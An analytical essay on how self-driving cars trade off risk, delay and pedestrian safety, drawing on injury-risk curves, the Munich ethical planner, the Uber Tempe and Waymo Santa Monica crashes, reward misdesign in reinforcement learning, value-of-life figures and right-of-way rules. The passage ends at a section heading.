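### Impact speed and the protection of a car body

How badly a pedestrian is hurt depends heavily on the car's speed at impact. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) estimates the relationship from 202 crashes. When a car of median height hits a pedestrian at 15 mph (24 km/h), the chance of a serious injury is 9 per cent. At 35 mph (56 km/h) it is 52 per cent, according to Carrier Management (2024). For the median pickup, the chance rises from 11 to 91 per cent. Everyone in the sample was at least 16 (European Transport Safety Council, *Vehicle height increases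 risk of fatal injury to pedestrians*, 2025), so the curve may not hold for children.

In a widely quoted American study of crashes from the 1990s, Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10 per cent at an impact speed of 23 mph (37 km/h), 25 per cent at 32 mph and 50 per cent at 42 mph. Those figures may be too low for today's taller vehicles. *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* links tall front ends to a risk of death about 45 per cent higher than with low, sloped ones.

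Passengers are much safer than a pedestrian in the same collision, both because they have seat belts and airbags and because the car is much heavier than the pedestrian. Suppose an 1,800 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian, and the two move on together. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 38 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

A planner that counts everyone's injuries equally and minimises the total will therefore usually favour people outside the car, even without a rule that puts pedestrians first. This advantage can disappear when the car is full, or when avoiding people outside would mean a head-on crash for the passengers.

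### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built this kind of calculation into working software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

The planner uses a neural network to predict each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. For each candidate trajectory, the planner calculates p, the probability of a collision with each person at each moment.

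It then estimates the harm H that the collision would do. The masses, speeds and angle of the two parties determine Δv, the change in speed that each would undergo, and a formula fitted to US crash records converts this into a number between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants c₀ and c₁ come from the crash records, and c_area depends on the point of impact. H is the probability of at least a "serious" injury on a standard medical scale. It rises along an S-shaped curve as Δv grows, with separate curves fitted for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age and gender. They also declined to decide whether death is worse than lifelong disability, so a broken thigh bone and a death can both count simply as serious injuries.

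A person's risk from a trajectory is the highest value that p × H reaches at any moment along it. The planner sorts the candidate trajectories into four groups: physically impossible, leading to a collision, exceeding a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It then chooses from the best group that isn't empty. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum risk and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however late its passenger is. Among valid trajectories, the planner picks the one with the lowest total penalty for risk, discomfort and delay. If none is valid, it compares the trajectories by risk alone.

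The cost of risk combines four principles, which Geisslinger and colleagues write as

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

where each w is a weight that somebody has to choose:

- J_B, the "Bayes" term, is the average risk across all the road users that the car has detected. Minimising it minimises total expected harm.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
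- J_M, the "maximin" term, is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J_R, the responsibility term, is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by r, that person's share of responsibility for it. The minus sign makes the planner care less about risks that people bring on themselves.

Road users bear responsibility if they break traffic rules, drive a heavy vehicle, or could have avoided the crash, as the rear driver usually could in a rear-end collision. The responsibility value, r, is always below 1, so everyone's risk still counts. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

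The first and last terms have the same weight so that the planner never gains by endangering the person at fault. This works only if J_R is also an average, but in the printed formula it is a plain sum. With four road users, more danger to anyone whose responsibility is above one quarter would then lower the combined value of those two terms.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were constructed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users don't react to the car.

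They then compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner put the car at a similar level of risk as the selfish planner did, but it put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at significantly less risk.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because those risks are the software's own estimates, which the ethical planner is built to minimise. Geisslinger and colleagues also added up the harm from crashes that happened in the simulations. By that measure, pedestrians and cyclists did about as well under the selfish planner as under the ethical one. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the method prevents any injuries to cyclists.

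### Between a truck and a cyclist

Geisslinger and colleagues tested only one set of weights, all equal, and hoped that society would agree on the real ones. A small example with invented figures shows how much the choice of weights matters.

A self-driving car with one passenger is passing between a truck in the next lane and a cyclist near the kerb. At 40 km/h, hitting the cyclist would cause them a harm of 0.5, and scraping the truck would cause the passenger a harm of 0.2. Nobody else is in danger. The car can keep to the middle of the gap, move nearer the truck, or drive right beside it. It can also keep to the middle at 20 km/h, which halves both harms but doubles the time spent alongside. We assume this also doubles the chance of each collision. The table shows the number of collisions per million passes multiplied by the harm.

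| Option | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Difference | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, 40 km/h | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 34 | 26 | 0.5 |
| Nearer the truck, 40 km/h | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 | 30 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Beside the truck, 40 km/h | 32 × 0.5 = 16 | 80 × 0.2 = 16 | 32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middle, 20 km/h | 120 × 0.25 = 30 | 40 × 0.1 = 4 | 34 | 26 | 0.25 |

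Driving in the middle gives the cyclist more than seven times the passenger's risk, even though it looks fair. A car that minimises total harm moves nearer the truck, while one that equalises risk drives right beside it, where the total is slightly higher. On its own, the equality rule is flawed because it would rate a manoeuvre that gave both people a risk of 40 just as highly.

"Worst-off first" could mean two things. If the worst-off person is the one with the highest risk, the car again drives beside the truck, where neither person's risk exceeds 16. But the maximin term depends only on how bad the worst possible injury is, not on its probability. Under that rule the car drives in the middle at 20 km/h, where the cyclist's risk is nearly twice as high.

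The planner combines these rules, though this example leaves out delay and discomfort. With only the Bayes and equality terms, the car moves from "nearer the truck" to "beside the truck" once the equality weight exceeds a tenth of the Bayes weight. Adding the maximin term at equal weight is no more neutral than any other weighting. The result then depends on the power γ, because harms are numbers like 0.5 while the risks here are a few millionths. If γ is 10, the maximin term far outweighs the others and the car slows to 20 km/h. If γ is 20, the term is close to zero and the car drives beside the truck at 40 km/h.

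Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, cite a published comment arguing that the Munich planner's principles can directly oppose each other. They also object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's perspective. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, it may have calculated that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know that.

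Their own planner estimates the risk of each encounter from both sides and accounts for how predictable the car's movements are to the other road user. In 683 simulated scenarios, it minimised either the car's risk, the other road users' risk, or the average of the two. Minimising the average, rather than only the car's risk, raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Minimising only the other road users' risk produced the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car.

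Consideration for others didn't always slow the car down, either. It merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise dropped back and waited for a larger one. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated traffic did not respond to the car, whereas a real driver might have closed the gap.

### Uber's brakes in Tempe

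On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with self-driving software and a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did.

Uber's self-driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. The system was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

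The software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and from then on it worked as Uber had designed it. Uber had capped its braking at 7 metres per second squared, although the car could have managed about 9 on that road, and had limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that second, it would brake to the limit only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

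The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The NTSB's preliminary report had described the aim as reducing "erratic vehicle behavior", according to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*. The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes for nothing endangers its occupants and the people behind it. In 25 of the test fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had run into the back of an Uber car, although the NTSB does not say how many of those followed needless braking. Uber's one-second delay protected the occupants and the people behind but put anyone in front at greater risk.

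The limit on how quickly braking could build up had a large effect on the impact speed, though an engineer could easily think of it as a setting for passenger comfort. On the NTSB's figures, and ignoring any lag in the brakes, braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, compared with about 35 mph with the limit in force.

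Volvo's emergency braking was inactive because Uber's design switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its system on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB concluded that the testing was more dangerous because the software did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber has since changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

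### Test drivers injured by braking

A car that brakes more readily shifts some injuries from people outside to people inside. In 2026 TechCrunch obtained US workplace-safety records on robotaxi test drivers at Waymo and Zoox. The records list at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that the injuries include sprains, back pain and whiplash. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work.

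Few people would want that car to have braked more gently, but the stops that protected nobody are harder to defend. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Zoox drivers described abrupt braking for road debris that did not exist, and that Waymo's cars braked hard for no clear reason in at least two incidents. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven. Waymo likewise pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators on board.

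Two dozen injuries over that distance is not many, but the records cover only workers. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that paying passengers have experienced sudden stops too. People behind the car also bear some of the risk. US regulators opened an investigation into Zoox in 2024 after its vehicles braked suddenly and two motorcycles ran into the back of them (The Washington Times, 2024).

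A planner that minimises total expected harm will often brake for false alarms. Let h be the expected harm from a hard stop to everyone in and behind the car, p the probability that a hazard is real, and H the harm that stopping would prevent if it is. The car should brake hard whenever p × H is greater than h. If h is 0.0005 and H is 0.5, it should brake hard for anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a person in its path. Most of those stops would be needless, but each would still have been the right decision. Better sensors would prevent many of the needless stops without making pedestrians less safe, whereas raising the threshold would shift risk back onto pedestrians.

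The calculation works only if it includes h. The Munich planner counts harm only from collisions and treats sudden braking as discomfort, although sudden braking can injure someone badly enough to keep them off work for half a year.

### Passengers trapped in a stationary car

In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them. The car did not drive off because he was so close. When the passengers called Waymo, staff said they would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. The car was able to leave after about six minutes, when the man moved far enough away, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). Waymo called the incident a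 "rare occurrence".

In May two men stopped another Waymo in the city, climbed on it and smashed its windows while Sherman Watson was inside. Remote staff again declined to move the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared for his life.

Waymo's policy works like a hard constraint that protects people outside the car. It suits ordinary traffic, where a person standing against the bumper may be a child or someone picking up a dropped phone, but during an attack the person outside creates the danger. A responsibility term would give less weight to the attacker's risk, and the German ethics rules' protection for "non-involved parties" would presumably not cover him.

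SFist asks whether Fulop's car should have tried to get away even if it might have hit the attacker or a pedestrian. Pedestrians were at risk because bystanders had gathered and were cheering the man on. Creeping forward at walking pace is a possible compromise, but it could still badly injure someone who fell under the wheels. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Waymo's former competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street while pulling over at low speed. A harm formula based on change in speed overlooks this danger and would rate creeping forward as almost harmless.

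Passengers also disagree about the policy. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its approach. Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, but he told the same reporters that he had felt safe inside. He thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse.

If everybody knows that a self-driving car will never move while someone is close to it, anybody can trap its passengers by standing in front of it. To make an exception for attacks, the software would have to recognise an attack, and a stranger hammering on the window may be trying to warn the passengers about a fire. Support staff on the phone to the passengers can find out whether it is an attack, but in San Francisco they followed the same rule as the car and would not move it while someone was close.

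## How much safety may be traded for a shorter journey?

When somebody is standing close to the car, Waymo's rule puts that person's safety above any delay. A self-driving car that applied this ranking to a whole journey would stay parked, because all driving carries some risk. "Safety first" therefore only works as an instruction if somebody also decides which risks are small enough to take.

### Rankings, ceilings and sums

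A designer can keep the strict ranking but have the planner ignore differences in risk below some tolerance, say 1 in 100 million. Suppose routes A, B and C carry a risk of death of 1, 1.8 and 2.6 in 100 million, and the riskier routes are quicker. The planner chooses B over A and C over B, because the difference in risk is within the tolerance and the second route is quicker. But it chooses A over C, because their risks differ by more than the tolerance and A is safer. No route beats both of the others, so the car's route depends on the order in which the software compares them.

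A risk ceiling, like the maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner, avoids this problem, but it has to be set for a given stretch of driving, such as a manoeuvre or a trip. A limit of 1 in 10 million per manoeuvre allows a risk of about 1 in 100,000 over a trip with a hundred manoeuvres. With a limit per trip, a car could use up its permitted risk at one awkward junction and be unable to finish the journey. A ceiling alone also won't make the planner choose a trajectory that has half the risk but takes a second longer.

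A weighted sum does supply that reason, because it converts every bit of risk into an equivalent number of seconds. But a long enough delay can then outweigh any risk. Suppose a planner seeks the lowest total, counting 1 point for each second of delay and 300 points for a collision, and a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane. If the planner expects to wait more than five minutes, driving into the lorry gets the better score. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) warns of this failure in reward functions, which are cost functions with the sign reversed, so the planner seeks the highest total instead of the lowest.

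### Scoring a crash above staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for such mistakes in research on reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten in detail, in most cases after asking the researchers for information missing from the papers.

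Knox and colleagues' simplest test compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They could score both drives under nine of the ten reward functions, and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine.

The other two reward functions got the order right, but that leaves open how many crashes they would tolerate. To find out, Knox and colleagues added a third drive, which reaches the destination safely, and looked for the indifference point. This is the probability of success, p, at which setting off scores exactly as well as staying parked:

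G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a drive. Rearranging gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points for each kilometre of progress and subtracts 60 for a collision. On a 10 km trip, arriving safely scores 100, crashing halfway scores 50 − 60 = −10, and staying parked scores 0. Under this function, a car that crashes halfway on ten trips out of eleven and completes the other has an average score of 0, the same as if it had stayed parked.

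Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance per collision:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

In the example, this comes to (0.1 + 0.5) × 10, or 6 km. This matches the penalty of 60 points, which cancels out the reward for 6 km of driving. With a penalty of 40, a crash would score +10 and the function would fail even the simpler test.

Matching the safety of ordinary human drivers requires a much larger penalty. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite an estimate that US drivers have a police-reported collision about once every 500,000 miles (800,000 km). In the example, requiring that level of safety would take a penalty of 8 million points, 80,000 times the reward for completing the trip.

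Knox and colleagues compared the nine published functions with the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, which they estimated roughly by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest function, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would have been acceptable.

These research projects were published between 2017 and 2020, and one was about a racing video game, so the result is not evidence about the robotaxis now on the road. But it shows how easily a bad exchange rate goes unnoticed. All eight teams that described their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A car can drive acceptably in the tested conditions because of how it learned, even though its reward function would favour terrible behaviour in other conditions.

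Small penalties are useful early in training, when the software crashes constantly. If each crash carries a penalty of 8 million points, the software may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then learn nothing more. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This keeps the training aid separate from the specification, which most of the papers had not done.

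### Progress, lawfulness and a pleasant ride

As well as getting the collision penalty right, designers have to define what it is weighed against. Knox and colleagues tried to write down three aspects of good driving and had trouble with each.

The share of the route that the car has covered is an obvious but flawed measure of progress. It gives the same average score to a taxi service that abandons every passenger halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most people would much prefer the service that cancels. A better measure would reflect how much reaching a particular spot is worth to the passenger. That depends on things like whether they are going to the pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack, which the car seldom knows.

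Lawfulness has no natural unit. Breaking a traffic law can mean losing money, spending hours in court or even going to prison, and a designer has to convert all of these into one number. Counting only the driver's penalties leaves out the harm to everybody else, but adding that harm may count the same collision twice.

Passengers' experience matters separately from their safety. A passenger can be frightened when a car brakes later than they would have, even though it was always going to stop. Surveys could measure this, but people don't report their experience very reliably, and few want to answer questions after every ride. Knox and colleagues wonder whether looking at who books again would be better. That seems sensible, though some customers may book again because the car drives alarmingly fast.

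Later research had not settled these definitions. Many of the reward functions that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn reward for driving away from its destination. Others set a fixed target speed, typically based on the legal limit, regardless of traffic or weather. The simplest safety term subtracts the same penalty for every collision, so a scrape in a car park counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative multiplies the penalty by the square of the car's speed plus 0.5, so a collision at 40 km/h is penalised nearly 1.8 times as heavily as one at 30 km/h.

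### The price of a minute

Knox and colleagues tentatively propose expressing everything in money, to avoid having to invent weights for converting minutes into injuries. Governments already do this when they decide whether a new road is worth building. They use a value of travel time and a value of a statistical life, which is the amount assigned to preventing one expected death.

The second figure is based on what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, and is not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the value for 2024 in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). The value for 2025 is $14.2 million.

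A comparison by Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal value of an hour of local personal travel as $21.80 in 2024 dollars, or about 36 cents a minute. Dividing the value of a minute by $13.7 million gives the risk of death that may be traded for a saved minute, which is 2.7 in 100 million.

Using other official values changes the answer. The table pairs values from the same year so that inflation cancels out. The British figures are those the Department for Transport has used to appraise transport schemes, in 2010 prices, with the value of a life rounded.

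| Official values | One hour of travel | Preventing one death | Risk of death that one minute buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, local personal trip | $21.80 | $13.7 million | 2.7 in 100 million |
| US federal, trip between cities | $28.20 | $13.7 million | 3.4 in 100 million |
| California's value of time, federal value of life | $16.45 | $11.8 million | 2.3 in 100 million |
| Britain, commuting | £9.95 | about £1.6 million | about 10 in 100 million |
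| Britain, other personal trip | £4.54 | about £1.6 million | about 5 in 100 million |

By official values, saving a minute justifies almost four times as much risk for a British commuter as for an American on a local trip. To value the prevention of a death, American officials rely mainly on the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, while British officials rely largely on surveys. These methods give very different results, so the gap doesn't show that the British care less about dying. Methods also change within a country. The American figure began at $2.5 million in 1993, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). By 2012 it had risen to $9.1 million, far more than inflation can explain.

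A company using this method would also have to decide whether to value every passenger's time equally. The US Department of Transportation has based its values of travel time on a percentage of hourly income. If a robotaxi company used each passenger's own income, a passenger who earned ten times as much as another could impose ten times the risk on the same pedestrian for the same time saved. The company could avoid this by using an average for all passengers.

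The American rate, which counts one death as equal to 72 years of one traveller's time, supplies the figure missing from "be safe but quick". Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h before the person at the kerb delayed the car by about a second and a half, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 1.5 billion chance of preventing a death. If one such collision in ten were fatal, a 1 in 150 million chance of preventing a collision would be enough. Nobody can measure a probability that small for one person on one pavement, so even with an official exchange rate, the car's behaviour depends heavily on how its prediction software treats very unlikely events.

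### Mean speed and fatal crashes

The evidence is much better for whole roads than for single pedestrians. After studying changes in Swedish speed limits, the traffic researcher Göran Nilsson proposed a power model, in which fatal crashes rise with roughly the fourth power of the mean speed of traffic:

fatal crashes after / fatal crashes before = (mean speed after / mean speed before)⁴

Fatal crashes rise with about the fourth power of mean speed, so a 1 per cent rise in speed brings about 4 per cent more of them. This is partly because drivers have less time to react and partly because the injuries are worse, as the impact-speed curves for pedestrians also suggest. Rune Elvik's 2009 re-analysis of many studies of speed and crashes put the exponent at about 4 on rural roads but only about 2.6 in towns, though the estimate for towns has a wide margin of error.

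Combining this with the price of a minute gives a best speed. US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to federal figures quoted by Human Progress (2026). Suppose a car with one occupant makes a 10-mile trip at 30 mph, at that average risk. The trip takes 20 minutes, and 100 million such trips would be expected to involve 11 deaths.

At 33 mph the trip is 1.8 minutes shorter. At the federal rate for local trips, the time saved over 100 million trips is worth as much as preventing 4.8 deaths. With an exponent of 4, the higher speed adds 5.1 deaths, which slightly outweighs the time saved. With an exponent of 2.6 it adds only 3.1, so the car should speed up. The best speed is about 31 mph with an exponent of 4 and about 36 mph with an exponent of 2.6. If the exponent is 4 but the car uses the British value for commuting time, the best speed is about 41 mph.

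The calculation is crude because it ignores non-fatal injuries, which would favour lower speeds if counted, and applies a relationship about the average speed of all traffic to a single car. Still, it has an uncomfortable implication for companies whose cars crash less often than human drivers. If a car has half the human risk at every speed and the exponent stays at 4, its best speed rises to about 36 mph. At that speed its risk of a fatal crash per trip is 11 in 100 million, the same as the human driver's original risk. A planner that simply followed the official values would therefore use the whole safety gain to shorten journeys.

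### Whose minute, whose risk

The value of a statistical life reflects what people will give up to reduce their own risk. Someone who drives a little faster on an empty road accepts more risk to themselves in exchange for getting home sooner. If a robotaxi passes a school faster, the passenger saves time, but a child on the pavement bears most of the extra risk.

Suppose a company shortens 100 million rides by a minute each. Under the American values, that saving would justify up to 2.7 deaths. Passengers might reasonably have accepted the risk of being among those killed in exchange for faster rides, but pedestrians who never used the service would have borne that risk and got nothing in return.

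Economists can reply that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so the gains and risks even out. This argument resembles the German ethics commission's comparison with vaccination and has the same weakness, because the risks don't even out for a child who walks everywhere. Economists can argue more convincingly that a robotaxi that hesitates less also saves time for everybody behind it, including people on buses.

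Road authorities use one value of life whoever bears the risk, but they are spending public money on roads that anyone can use. A company selling rides has less justification for doing this. It could give more weight to risk to outsiders than to risk to passengers. If it counted outsiders' risk double, each minute saved would justify only half as much of it. The company could also use the official exchange rate between time and risk for its passengers and set a low ceiling on risk to anyone else. Someone would still have to choose a number for the ceiling, but the company could not raise it by citing how much its customers value their time.

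Children raise a further difficulty because the official values are averages for adults. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. It dropped the policy on 24 February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who told the Commission there was "no sound rationale" for doubling the value. At $26 million, saving a minute would justify a risk of only 1.4 in 100 million to a child, compared with 2.7 in 100 million to an adult.

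### The approach speed in Santa Monica

The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica in January had no passenger whose journey it could shorten. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), it had just dropped somebody off in front of an elementary school, turned left and driven on at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the tall SUV in front of it. The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

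Newton argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car had therefore probably broken the 15 mph limit moments before. That doesn't follow, because the car could have sped up gently after leaving the zone. If hard braking took up the last 11 feet or so, an acceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared would have taken the car from 15 mph at the end of the zone to 17 mph when it braked. Newton also reports a finding that the car did not behave recklessly, but the NTSB's preliminary account contains no such finding and describes every aspect of the crash as still under investigation.

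Waymo defended its car's braking. Its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) called the difference between the car's impact speed of under 6 mph and a modelled human's 14 mph a "material safety benefit". The human figure came from NIEON, Waymo's older computer model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, write that the model "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the car under test, including its speed. The simulated human therefore approached the child at 17 mph because the Waymo did, so the comparison does not test the car's choice of speed.

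Judging by the company's own numbers, a slightly lower speed would probably have let the car stop in time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, which is just under 16². If the car had started braking at the same place and just as hard, it would have stopped short of the girl from any speed below about 16 mph. By the same reasoning, the attentive human in Waymo's model, who starts braking later, would have stopped from 10 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent human would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided a panic stop. He adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

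Choosing the right speed is easy after a crash, so it is fairer to ask whether slowing down was worthwhile beforehand. Driving 100 metres at 15 mph takes less than two seconds longer than at 17. The car was empty, so the delay would most likely have affected the next customer. Federal guidance on public transport counts waiting time double, which makes the delay worth about 2 cents, the same as avoiding a 1 in 650 million risk of death. If one such collision in a hundred would kill a child, slowing to 15 mph was worthwhile as long as it had more than a 1 in 6.5 million chance of preventing a collision. The chance was very probably higher than that beside a line of cars with children getting out, so by this estimate 17 mph was too fast, even though it was well below the limit.

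Some local parents took Waymo's side. Leonora Camner, a Santa Monica parent and safe-streets advocate, told the Los Angeles Times that more Waymos, together with better street design, would make streets safer for children. She may be right even if the cars' speed outside schools is badly chosen, since a fleet can still be safer than human drivers overall. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo to stop offering rides at drop-off and pick-up times after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Like a strict ranking, this would remove the risk from those cars by giving up all the journeys, but only for a couple of hours a day.

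Waymo has since worked with Delft University of Technology to develop ReD (Reference Driver), a model that could address the missing question (Waymo, 2026). Unlike NIEON, ReD can simulate how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids getting into a conflict. The announcement gives no result for Santa Monica, where a simulated driver who chose their own approach speed would be a much better comparison.

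In the investigation announced in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the federal regulator NHTSA asked Waymo how it works out the speed limit in a school zone and whether its cars treat school zones differently from place to place. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

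## When must the car give way to someone on foot?

A car that approaches slowly enough to stop still has to decide whether to stop. Depending on the country and the road markings, a person at the kerb may already have the right to go first, may gain it by stepping onto the road, or may not have it.

### Six versions of the duty

The table compares drivers' main duties in six places, on roads without traffic lights. Drivers also have a general duty of care, so a driver who could easily have stopped may be at fault even if the pedestrian had no priority.

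| Place | Marked crossing | Unmarked crossing at a junction | Between junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Must give way to someone on a zebra crossing; should give way to someone waiting | When turning, should give way to someone crossing or waiting | No priority for pedestrians |
| Germany | Must let anyone cross who recognisably wants to | When turning, must take special care and wait if necessary | No priority for pedestrians |
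| Japan | Must stop for someone crossing or about to cross | Must not obstruct someone crossing | No priority for pedestrians |
| China | Must slow down, and stop for someone crossing | Must give way to someone crossing | Must give way to someone crossing |
| California | Must yield to someone crossing | Must yield to someone crossing | Pedestrians must yield to any car close enough to be an immediate hazard |
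| New York City | Must yield to someone crossing | Must yield to someone crossing | Crossing is legal, but pedestrians must yield |

In Great Britain, *The Highway Code* uses "must" where breaking the rule is an offence and "should" where it is not, although a court may still take a broken "should" into account. Since January 2022, its guidance has been that drivers turning at a junction should give way to people waiting to cross as well as to people already crossing. At a zebra crossing, the legal duty to give way starts later. Under *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016*, pedestrians have precedence only once they are on the carriageway within the crossing, where a car can hit them, and only if no part of the vehicle entered the crossing first.

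In Germany, drivers must wait at a zebra crossing for anyone who recognisably wants to use it, even if that person is still on the pavement, according to *Verhalten an Fußgängerüberwegen*, a Bremen police leaflet from Polizeirevier Horn. Without the stripes, the same person may have no priority. This is the case at traffic islands, even though they can have a good safety record, according to guidance from the state of Saxony (Freistaat Sachsen).

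Recent American reforms of jaywalking, which means crossing where or when the rules forbid it, changed what the police may do to pedestrians without changing drivers' duties. Since 2023, police in California may stop a jaywalker only if a reasonably careful person would have seen an immediate danger of a collision. New York City made it legal to cross outside a crosswalk or against the signal from February 2025. Neither reform gave pedestrians priority over cars in the middle of a block.

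The rules also differ on how a car should approach a crossing that looks empty. Singapore's *Road Traffic Act*, published by Singapore Statutes Online, requires drivers to approach every crossing at a speed that lets them stop before reaching it. Read literally, the rule would limit a car to about 24 km/h at ten metres from the crossing and 14 km/h at five metres, even with nobody in sight, given the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the person at the kerb. Japanese law has a similar requirement but lifts it where clearly nobody is about to cross. Even so, a Japanese driver who sees no pedestrian sometimes has to stop. Hyogo Prefectural Police tell drivers to stop before passing a car that has halted at a crosswalk, because it may be hiding someone. German lawyers mostly hold that drivers need not slow down at a zebra crossing unless they can see that someone wants to use it.

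### Deciding that somebody wants to cross

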